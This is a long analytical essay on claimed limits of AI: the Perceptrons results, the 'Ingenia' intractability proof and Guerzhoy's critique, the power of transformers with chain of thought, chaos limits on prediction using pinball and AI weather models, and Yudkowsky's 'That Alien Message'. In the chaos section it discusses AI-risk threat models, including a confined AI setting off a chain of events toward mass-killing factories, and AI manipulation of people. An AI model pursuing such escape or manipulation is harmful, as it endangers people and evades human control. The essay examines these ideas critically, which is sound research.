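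The book's main theorems concerned larger machines, in which fixed detectors, each connected to some of an image's points, feed a single threshold unit. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can't tell whether the number of black points is odd unless at least one detector is connected to all the points. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, the machine needs detectors connected to more points as the image grows. These are limit claims about a clearly stated class of machines, and they are still true.

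Researchers had known since the 1940s that several layers of threshold units could compute any logical function, but many readers took the book to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. Researchers lacked a good way to train several layers, because Rosenblatt's procedure gives no way to tell which hidden unit caused a mistake. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to many layers to be sterile, but they called this an intuitive judgement and thought it important to investigate. Funding for neural networks shrank in the following years, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. One of the networks they trained with it learned exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert's expectation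 about many layers turned out to be wrong, though their theorems still hold.

### Intractability and the worst case

*Perceptrons* dealt with whether a machine can represent the right answer at all, while a more recent theorem deals with whether any method can find it in a reasonable time. Explaining the theorem requires some terms from computer science.

A problem is *tractable* if some method solves every instance of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n², and *intractable* if no such method exists. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to complete 2ⁿ steps.

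The class *NP* contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, whether or not it can find them quickly. A problem is *NP-hard* if anyone with a quick method for solving it could turn that into a quick method for every problem in NP. Almost all computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no quick method, which would mean that NP-hard problems have none either. This conjecture is very well supported, but nobody has proved it.

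NP-hardness is a *worst-case result*, because a method counts as quick only if it is quick on every instance. It may be a very poor guide to the instances people care about. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points from a chip design and proved that none was shorter. Simplified models of protein folding are also NP-hard, although cells fold proteins constantly.

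In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of training examples. Engineers still haven't found a quick method for this problem, but they now train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. They use smooth units instead of sharp thresholds, use far more units than the task needs, and accept small errors.

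### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can tractably create human-like AI by machine learning. It imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build such an AI from examples of what people do. The engineer has perfect data and can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The paper also accepts that human thought is a kind of computation, which guarantees that a program that behaves like a human being exists. These assumptions all make the engineer's job easier, so they are conservative in a proof that the engineer must fail.

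The formal problem, *AI-by-Learning*, represents a situation s as a string of n bits and a behaviour as a string of m bits. For each situation, some set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. The engineer can repeatedly sample pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, and has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour is human-like. If one behaviour in four is human-like, for example, A has to do slightly better than 25%. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as it succeeds with some probability δ(n). ε and δ only have to be *non-negligible*, meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. With d = 1 and situations of 100 bits, beating chance by one percentage point on one attempt in a hundred would be enough.

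The proof is a *reduction*. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a quick method for AI-by-Learning would also provide a quick method for *Perfect-vs-Chance*, a problem that is intractable, as a 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara implies. The input to this problem is samples of pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given that one of them does. Either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 100 and c is 1/2, this upper limit is 1/2 + 1/1,024, or about 50.1%.

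Suppose someone had a quick method for AI-by-Learning. They could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K equal to k, and run the learning method on the samples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. A million of them measure its accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points.
3. Repeat the first two steps, since the method may succeed only rarely. If it works one time in a hundred, a thousand runs give a 99.996% chance of at least one success.
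4. Take the most accurate program. If it is right about 51% of the time, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no program of that size could exceed 50.1%. If no run does noticeably better than chance, answer that there is no perfect program.

All of this is quick if the learning method is quick. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no quick method, neither does AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues call any AI system that people might build in the next few decades a "decoy" that can't even approximately match human behaviour. They say such systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however much the systems improve. They also reject learning human abilities one at a time, arguing that anyone who could quickly learn the parts and put them together would have solved the intractable problem. Members of the team repeated the conclusion in 2026, adding that the Sun would die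 out before machine learning produced AGI.

### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the symbol D changes meaning. D is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues describe the engineer's task, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on samples from that distribution. The reduction would then fail at its first step and produce no contradiction.

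The proof does work if the learning method has to succeed on every such distribution. But then it shows only that every quick method fails on some distribution, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s. The conclusion about AI requires human behaviour to be a distribution on which every quick method fails. That doesn't follow, because each method could fail on a different distribution.

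Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. Guerzhoy points out that a person's chess moves depend on the rules of chess, and that the images people respond to are highly structured. A method could exploit these regularities even if it failed on the distributions that make the general problem hard.

The formal definition of AI-by-Learning does not refer to people, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then also show that no quick method can learn to classify the photographs. Yet in 2012 a neural network included the correct label among its five best guesses about 85% of the time, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses from 1,000 labels. Guerzhoy allows a remote possibility that the task is intractable despite the network's success, so he gives a simpler example, telling whether an image's average brightness is above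 or below the middle of the scale. The proof would make this task intractable too, but a few lines of code can learn it for images of any size, so the proof must be flawed.

The same substitution is awkward for van Rooij and colleagues when the learner is a child. Children come to behave like the people around them partly by observing examples, and the theorem doesn't restrict the learning method, so it should apply to a child's brain too. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution has built a lot into the brain before it sees any examples, but an engineer can build things into a learning program too.

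These built-in assumptions are called *inductive biases*, and Guerzhoy thinks any repaired proof would have to deal with them. According to the *no free lunch* theorems, all learning methods do equally well on unseen examples on average across every possible rule. If all ways of labelling pictures are equally likely, the labels of a thousand pictures give no information about the label of the next. A method can do better in practice only by favouring some rules over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small detectors across the whole image, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in the frame. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover the right biases for AGI, but says nobody has proved that they won't.

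If D meant only human behaviour, the claim that no quick method exists would be false under the paper's own assumptions. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a human-like program of at most K bits exists. A method that ignores the data and prints this program would finish in about K steps. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but it exists in the mathematical sense that the theorem uses. To avoid this trivial solution, a proof has to consider a class of distributions or restrict the methods to ones that people could find.

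Guerzhoy considers one way to repair the proof. People can follow algorithms, and nobody can learn to predict the results of some algorithms from examples, such as a cryptographic hash function, which thoroughly scrambles its input. But people usually need pen and paper to carry out long algorithms. The algorithm may be easy to learn if the training examples include the written steps, and the task becomes unnatural if they don't. A machine can't predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but other people can't either, so this failure doesn't make the machine less human-like.

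These objections also apply to the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Assuming perfect data and unlimited choice of methods makes the engineer's problem easier than the real one, but replacing human behaviour with an arbitrary distribution may make it much harder, so the result isn't a lower bound.

### How far the conclusion survives

Van Rooij and colleagues have a partial answer to the charge that their distribution is arbitrary. According to Guerzhoy, their paper and a social-media post by van Rooij both imply that the distribution's being efficient for a computer to sample matters. Guerzhoy replies that a distribution can meet this condition and still be full of strings that no person would produce. The 2026 restatement relies on the original proof and doesn't supply a mathematical description of human behaviour.

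Van Rooij has also presented the theorem more cautiously, claiming in a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024) that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is easier to defend, but practical learning methods do make such assumptions.

The low standard in AI-by-Learning makes the theorem more impressive, but it also makes the conclusion about real systems easier to refute. A language model asked for the capital of France will almost always give an answer that a person might give, while a random string of letters would almost never be such an answer. Current systems therefore do far better than chance on everyday questions. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in trivially simple situations and expect it to disappear as situations become more complex. But the theorem describes what happens as n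 grows without limit and doesn't specify the length at which learning becomes impractical, so it can't support a prediction about the next few decades.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning can produce AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that something possible in principle may be infeasible in practice. But they go too far when they say that calling AGI inevitable requires a proof that some quick method will find it. Few people can justify a word as strong as "inevitable", but engineers often have good reason to expect success without a theorem.

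Others have drawn even broader conclusions from related work. In 2021 Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and van Rooij proved that working out an explanation of limited length from data about behaviour can be NP-hard, even if the data are perfect. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* calls such results "a major impediment to mechanism and computational models of the mind". But the difficulty of discovering how something works is not evidence that it isn't a machine. For example, nobody can work out the key of a good cipher from its output, even when a machine produced that output.

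### Transformers and written steps

Guerzhoy's remark that written steps can make an algorithm easier to learn has a parallel in the theory of *transformers*, the neural networks behind most current language models. A transformer divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates all the tokens at once, so a longer text increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers.

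Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarise earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in a class called *TC⁰*, whatever its weights. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates can include threshold units, so these circuits can compute exclusive-or.

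Transformers have difficulty following a long series of changes. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and somebody swaps pairs of cups n times. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps one after another, which takes n steps. Most theorists believe that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this puzzle for every series of swaps, however long, without writing out intermediate steps.

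Merrill and Sabharwal then studied transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique known as *chain of thought*. Each token the transformer writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers, so it can make a sequence of passes, one for each token. In the cup puzzle, it could write down the ball's position after every swap. The table gives their results for an input of length n, assuming the usual conjectures about complexity classes.

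| Written steps | What a transformer can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Following a machine with a fixed set of states, or finding whether a one-way route connects two points |
| About log n | At most, problems solvable with memory proportional to log n | Finding one-way routes, or solving systems of linear equations |
| About n | Follow any machine with a fixed set of states | Problems that need memory growing faster than n, or time growing much faster than n² |
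| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Problems that need more than polynomial time |

The transformer gains the additional power by imitating a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Before the next step, the transformer has to find which symbol is on the current square. It can use *attention*, the mechanism that combines information from earlier tokens, to add up the moves and find the current position. It then looks for the last token that records a write to that square.

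Attention produces averages instead of totals, so position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/20 after twenty, and a direct comparison would fail. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a *layer-norm hash*, which rescales the numbers so that equal positions match exactly. A transformer can then imitate t steps of a Turing machine with t written steps.

The construction requires an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design. It also requires the right weights, and the proof doesn't show that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. They show that about n² steps are enough to tell whether a route connects two points in a network, where n is the number of tokens needed to describe the network. For 10,000 tokens, that could mean 100 million steps, or about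 12 days at 100 tokens a second.

The TC⁰ result holds for transformers that answer at once, but it does not limit language models in general. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal cited experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at problems of this kind. Since 2024 developers have trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so developers no longer depend on immediate answers for hard problems.

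Even without written steps, the limit may matter only for very long inputs. In the cup puzzle, a machine can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one remains. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed set of states if its number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. A model with a hundred layers could therefore, in principle, follow a very long series of swaps, though training would still have to find suitable weights.

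Other theorists have begun to study training itself. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses whether a transformer can learn a step-by-step method that also works on problems longer than its training examples. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares written steps with extra computation inside the network. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) examines when a transformer can succeed without writing out intermediate steps.

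### What an impossibility proof would need

Each of these theorems is correct for its formal problem, but people apply it to a different one. They apply a result about a single layer to neural networks in general, a result about arbitrary distributions to human behaviour, and a result about immediate answers to everything a transformer can do. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) finds similar gaps in a wider range of arguments. Even those that can be stated formally are far from proofs, usually because cognitive science isn't developed enough or because a worst-case result doesn't settle the average case. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can adequately model the brain, but they don't have a theorem of this kind.

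Cryptography shows what a more relevant hardness result would look like. A cipher is useless if only its hardest messages are secure, so cryptographers need problems that are hard in nearly every case. Factoring an arbitrary number is often easy, since half of all numbers are even. RSA therefore uses the product of two large, randomly chosen primes, which, as far as anyone knows, is nearly always hard to factor.

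A proof about AI would similarly have to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, or that it belongs to a class in which every member is hard to learn. Either would require a mathematical description of at least the relevant structure of human behaviour, which nobody has. The proof would also have to allow for the methods and biases that engineers could realistically use, as well as written steps, external memory and other tools.

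To support a forecast, such a proof would also need numbers. A theorem that learning takes at least 10⁴⁰ operations for situations described in a thousand words would be a serious obstacle, because we could compare that number with what computers might be built to do. A theorem that the number of operations eventually grows faster than any power of n doesn't allow that comparison.

A reviewer can check any such argument with Guerzhoy's substitution, by replacing human behaviour with a task that machines have already learned and seeing whether the proof still works. This check requires little knowledge of complexity theory, but van Rooij and colleagues published their proof in a peer-reviewed journal without ruling out the substitution. A reviewer should also ask whether a small change to the machine would take it outside the theorem, as adding a second layer did for the perceptron and writing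 out intermediate steps did for the transformer.

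## Chaos and the limits of prediction

The theorems about learning apply to particular kinds of machine, but chaos theory limits any predictor, because the limit comes from the system being predicted. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and concluded that nothing in the future would be uncertain to it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that no real intellect could have such certainty. It assumes a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power and memory, restricted only by the laws of physics. Even this superintelligence couldn't measure anything perfectly, and in chaotic systems a tiny measurement error soon ruins a forecast.

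AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons why a machine might barely outperform people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that neither people nor machines can do it well, like pinball. The paper gives chess as an example of a task where machines had plenty of room to improve on people.

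### How errors grow

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An initial error δ₀ becomes, after time t, roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where the *Lyapunov exponent* λ measures the speed of growth. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends a forecast only a little. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds about ten more. By contrast, the error in the predicted position of a train moving at a steady speed grows in proportion to time, so measuring the speed a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast last a thousand times as long.

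A chaotic system can have simple, fully known equations and no randomness. Two copies of such a system that start in exactly the same state will behave identically forever.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) gives the example of a ball bouncing among three round disks. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and the disks stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The ball moves without friction and loses no energy when it bounces. A player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

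Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance b. It strikes at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second possible path runs parallel to the first, a tiny distance db away, and strikes at a slightly different angle, with db = R cos θ dθ. Since the ball leaves at the same angle as it arrives, the two outgoing paths differ in direction by 2dθ. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

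2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the centre of the next disk while the other misses it completely.

Placing the ball a thousand times more precisely would let a player predict only ln 1,000 / ln 5, or about 4.3, more bounces. A player who could place it to within 0.1 mm could predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would raise that to only about twelve.

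Most of Heninger's simplifications make the ball look more predictable than it is. Glancing hits spread the paths by more than a factor of five, and he ignores any initial error in the ball's direction, which would make the forecast fail sooner. But he is wrong that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. The principle sets a minimum for the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, so a heavy object can have a very definite position and speed at once. For an 80-gram ball crossing a 5 cm gap at one metre a second, the quantum limit is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, more than ten million times smaller than an atom. Vibrations and rough surfaces would limit the precision long before that. Even at the quantum limit, an error that grows fivefold with each bounce allows a forecast of only about 22 bounces instead of 12. A reviewer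 could find this mistake with a few lines of arithmetic, but correcting it barely weakens the argument.

### Prediction and control

Heninger also claims that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. His own description of professional pinball players contradicts this. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They score well by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. Heninger calculated a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the path of a ball that nobody touches, and that limit doesn't apply to the score a player can reach.

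Critics of the argument replied that an agent can control a system it can't predict. Suppose a machine could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next disk, where the machine would measure and correct it again. The error would never come near 2 cm, so the ball could keep bouncing indefinitely. The machine's instruments could be a million times less precise than those needed to predict 12 bounces without control.

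Engineers already do this with other unstable systems. In fusion experiments, fast feedback adjusts the magnets to hold plasma that would otherwise drift into the wall. A pendulum can balance upside down without any measurement if a motor shakes its pivot up and down quickly enough. Chaos can also help a controller, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed adjustments can keep a chaotic system on a regular path.

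To control a chaotic system, a controller has to stay in contact with it and correct errors faster than they grow. AI Impacts says people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but only by adjusting what they do every day. Chaos therefore rules out steering distant events with a single push. AI Impacts imagines a confined AI whose words slightly change someone's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends in factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could calculate such a chain in advance. But AI Impacts admits that few people's worries depend on this scenario, and an AI that could keep acting could check its progress and change its plan.

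An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on what it can't predict. A builder doesn't need to know the date of the next storm to make a roof that will survive it. If one button starts a chaotic game and another always gives the maximum prize, the best player presses the second without learning anything about the game.

These replies refute the inference from poor prediction to poor performance, which Landgrebe and Smith also make when they argue from complex systems to the impossibility of AGI. The replies don't refute the limit on forecasting. Skill at controlling a ball doesn't help someone who has to bet on where it will be after 30 bounces if nobody touches it.

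### Low ceilings and overall advantage

Another common reply is that a limit on one skill reveals little about an agent's overall advantage. This doesn't address the claim in Heninger and Johnson's title, which is only that a superintelligence would not know everything. But they also ask how much "ample headroom" there is above human ability, and the reply is a good one to that question. Software's advantages in speed and copying, for example, don't depend on forecasting the weather a month ahead.

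An agent that gets many attempts can gain a large advantage even if the ceiling on its predictive accuracy is low. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent bets.

Critics also objected that the argument would apply equally to people, who make plans that work in the same chaotic world any AI would face. To show that an AI would have little advantage over people, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth finding. Nobody has shown this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the steady progress of science.

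AI Impacts discusses a version of the argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who think intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests another explanation, that political and executive jobs depend more on charisma and other skills. It accepts that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains where events are chaotic, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. It says the argument is a reason to expect a smaller gap in skill, but does not show that the gap is close to zero.

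Exact forecasts can also fail while statistical ones succeed, as Heninger and Johnson acknowledge. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will probably be warmer than January. Statistical forecasts like this are often enough for an insurer or a farmer. They fail for systems whose statistics change unpredictably, or that settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start.

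AI Impacts puts the timescale of chaos in neurons at less than a second, and Heninger and Johnson suggest that such chaos could make a brain much harder to emulate and people harder to manipulate. But an emulation only has to think like a person, not have the same thoughts as the original. Swindlers and advertisers don't need to predict which individuals they will persuade either. A message that reaches a million readers and persuades one in a hundred persuades 10,000 people. AI Impacts thinks the ceiling on persuasion may be fairly low, but says it hasn't checked how effective human brainwashing has been, which would be an obvious test.

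### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have studied the limits of forecasting for decades, so weather offers a partial test of these ideas. By the usual estimate, nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. The two-week estimate is often credited instead to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz.

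In 1969 Lorenz argued for a stricter kind of limit than the one in pinball. In pinball, better measurement always adds some bounces, so there is no fixed maximum. Lorenz's simplified model of turbulence has many sizes of swirling motion, and errors spread from small swirls to larger ones. Small swirls also change faster, so errors pass through them more quickly. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from swirls of half the largest size to the largest, and each earlier step takes 63% as long as the one after it, which is the ratio that a standard theory of turbulence gives when sizes halve. The total time, starting from infinitely small swirls, is

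5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The five days are illustrative, but the sum is finite for any starting value. After ten halvings of the size of the smallest swirls measured, another halving would add little more than an hour to the forecast. Meteorologists often reserve the name *butterfly effect* for this finite limit, rather than using it for ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions.

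Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) describes how this happens in detailed simulations. Tiny errors grow so fast in storm clouds that the pattern of clouds becomes unpredictable within 6 to 12 hours. The errors then spread outwards through waves in the air, and after about two weeks affect even planet-sized patterns. Today's forecasts start with errors too large for this process to matter much, but it would dominate once starting errors fell to about 10% of their present size.

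Forecasts can therefore still improve. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 simulation study in which a tenfold reduction in starting error extended useful forecasts at middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other simulations give about 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics. *Ensemble forecasts*, which average many runs to remove some of the random error, have shown skill up to about 23 days. Heninger and Johnson's statement that simulations become useless after about 10 days thus describes single forecasts with current methods, and the physical limit may be well beyond 10 days.

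### Month-long forecasts made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on records from 1979 to 2015. They ran it from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each result with a reconstruction of the actual weather. They then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error and reran the forecast. This cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and every case improved by at least 77%.

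For 61 of the starting times, they extended the procedure to 32 days. The adjusted forecasts of air pressure patterns passed a common test of practical usefulness until day 27.5 and kept some detectable skill until day 33. Vonich and Hakim call this an existence proof that some starting conditions lead to skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks.

They found those conditions by using the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. Hindsight helps a great deal in a chaotic system. In Heninger's idealised game, a film of the first 20 bounces would reveal the ball's starting position to within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, far more precisely than a camera could measure it at the start. But nobody could use the film to predict those bounces, because they would already have happened. Vonich and Hakim agree that they have no way to find the best starting conditions in real time.

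The result might still show that the atmosphere is more predictable than Lorenz thought, if the adjustments corrected real errors in the starting conditions. There is some evidence that they did. The adjustments were about as large as typical measurement errors, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests the weather records underestimate. The procedure could also adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as it had to reproduce, so it had relatively little freedom.

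Vonich and Hakim then gave the adjusted conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. The adjusted conditions reduced its error at day four by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather couldn't use all of the adjusted data, which explains part of the difference, but much of GraphCast's improvement probably came from adjustments that compensated for that model's faults.

### Weather models without butterflies

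An AI model can forecast the weather well and still misrepresent how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Selz and Craig's *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics. The study ran each model from five starting states that differed by only a thousandth of today's typical uncertainty. In ICON the differences grew extremely fast at first. In Pangu-Weather the variance of the winds across the runs grew only about threefold in three days and ended up around 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Taken at face value, Pangu-Weather's results would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When the starting differences were as large as today's uncertainty, the two models mostly agreed.

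In their 2026 paper, Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast, and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, small errors did not grow rapidly at first. In others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in some models it depended on the type of processor. This weakens Vonich and Hakim's argument, since GraphCast may track the weather for a month only because it lacks the process that would spoil the forecast. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather, and suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns less than meteorologists think. Selz and Craig judged the models against a simulation, so neither side has directly measured how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

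*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why AI models forecast weather well without a butterfly effect. Weather records leave out small, fast motions, so models trained on them learn a smoother system in which errors grow more slowly. The paper tests this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on occasional values of the slow variables forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step showed rapid error growth like the real system's, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

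They found a similar pattern in the four published versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that runs in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that runs in one-hour steps gave them for only 2.0 days and showed more butterfly-like growth. Accumulated errors may explain part of the decline, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often and its designers meant it only to fill gaps between longer steps. Still, the experiments suggest that a forecaster can do better by learning the average effect of small motions than by trying to follow them, much as a pinball player does better by avoiding the disks.

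Newer models that produce many possible forecasts haven't clearly solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, but the models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The test used a single starting date. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the models began with errors that were already as large as they could get, so the test revealed little about early growth in those three.

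The strongest challenge to the month-long result comes from a later paper by the same researchers, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026). They kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, which reduced the error over ten days by 76%. Adjusting only the starting conditions reduced it by 79%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. Improving a past forecast by adjusting its starting conditions therefore doesn't show that the original conditions were at fault. When they accepted only changes to the starting conditions that also helped Pangu-Weather, the error reduction from those changes fell from 79% to 31% in GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. They now say they are uncertain whether their earlier result is evidence of a longer natural limit, and they can't separate real corrections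 from overfitting.

### From one limit to general ability

A limit on prediction limits what an AI can achieve only if every way of reaching the goal needs that prediction. For example, chaos probably prevents any AI from predicting in January the day on which a hurricane will strike Florida in September, but that doesn't stop an AI from reducing deaths, since stronger buildings and better evacuation plans would help whenever the hurricane came.

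The limit counts directly against claims that an AI could foresee the detailed course of events years ahead, or set off a long chain of accidents and know where it would end. More intelligence wouldn't help with either task, and more precise instruments would help only a little. The limit is a much weaker objection to claims that an AI could run a company or design a machine better than people can, because people already do both without such forecasts.

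The limit is also hard to quantify outside simple systems. Even for pinball with three disks and known equations, changing one assumption raised the limit from 12 bounces to 22. Meteorologists have good equations and decades of records, but they still disagree about whether large weather patterns are predictable for two weeks or much longer. AI Impacts thinks markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but nobody has the equations needed to calculate how far ahead an AI could predict them.

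## Whether an AI could make discoveries without experiments

Chaos limits forecasts even when a reasoner knows the equations, and scientists have usually needed experiments to find the equations in the first place. Some people think a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments, because human scientists use only a small part of the information in their observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known version of this claim in a 2008 short story.

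### A message from the stars

*That Alien Message* imagines a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and astronomers record the changes as binary digits. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a grid. A second grid arrives ten years later, and more follow. Physicists interpret the grids as successive pictures of a world with five spatial dimensions and work out much of its physics. The senders are slow-witted beings who are simulating our universe on a computer, and the humans eventually outwit them.

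Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He says the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the superintelligence would still be directly considering it.

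Yudkowsky accepts that finite data have limits. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Even so, 40 bits could single out one of a trillion equally likely hypotheses, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. He adds two conditions that matter for the apple example, which are that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version and that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. His standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that underlies AIXI and that no computer can run.

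### Listing a theory and confirming it

A reasoner can have the right theory on its list without having enough data to single it out. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, long before Einstein needed it for general relativity, so a reasoner could plausibly reach Einstein's equations by exploring mathematics. To choose between two theories A and B, however, it needs an observation that they predict differently. Bayes' rule gives

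P(A|data) / P(B|data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data|A) / P(data|B)].

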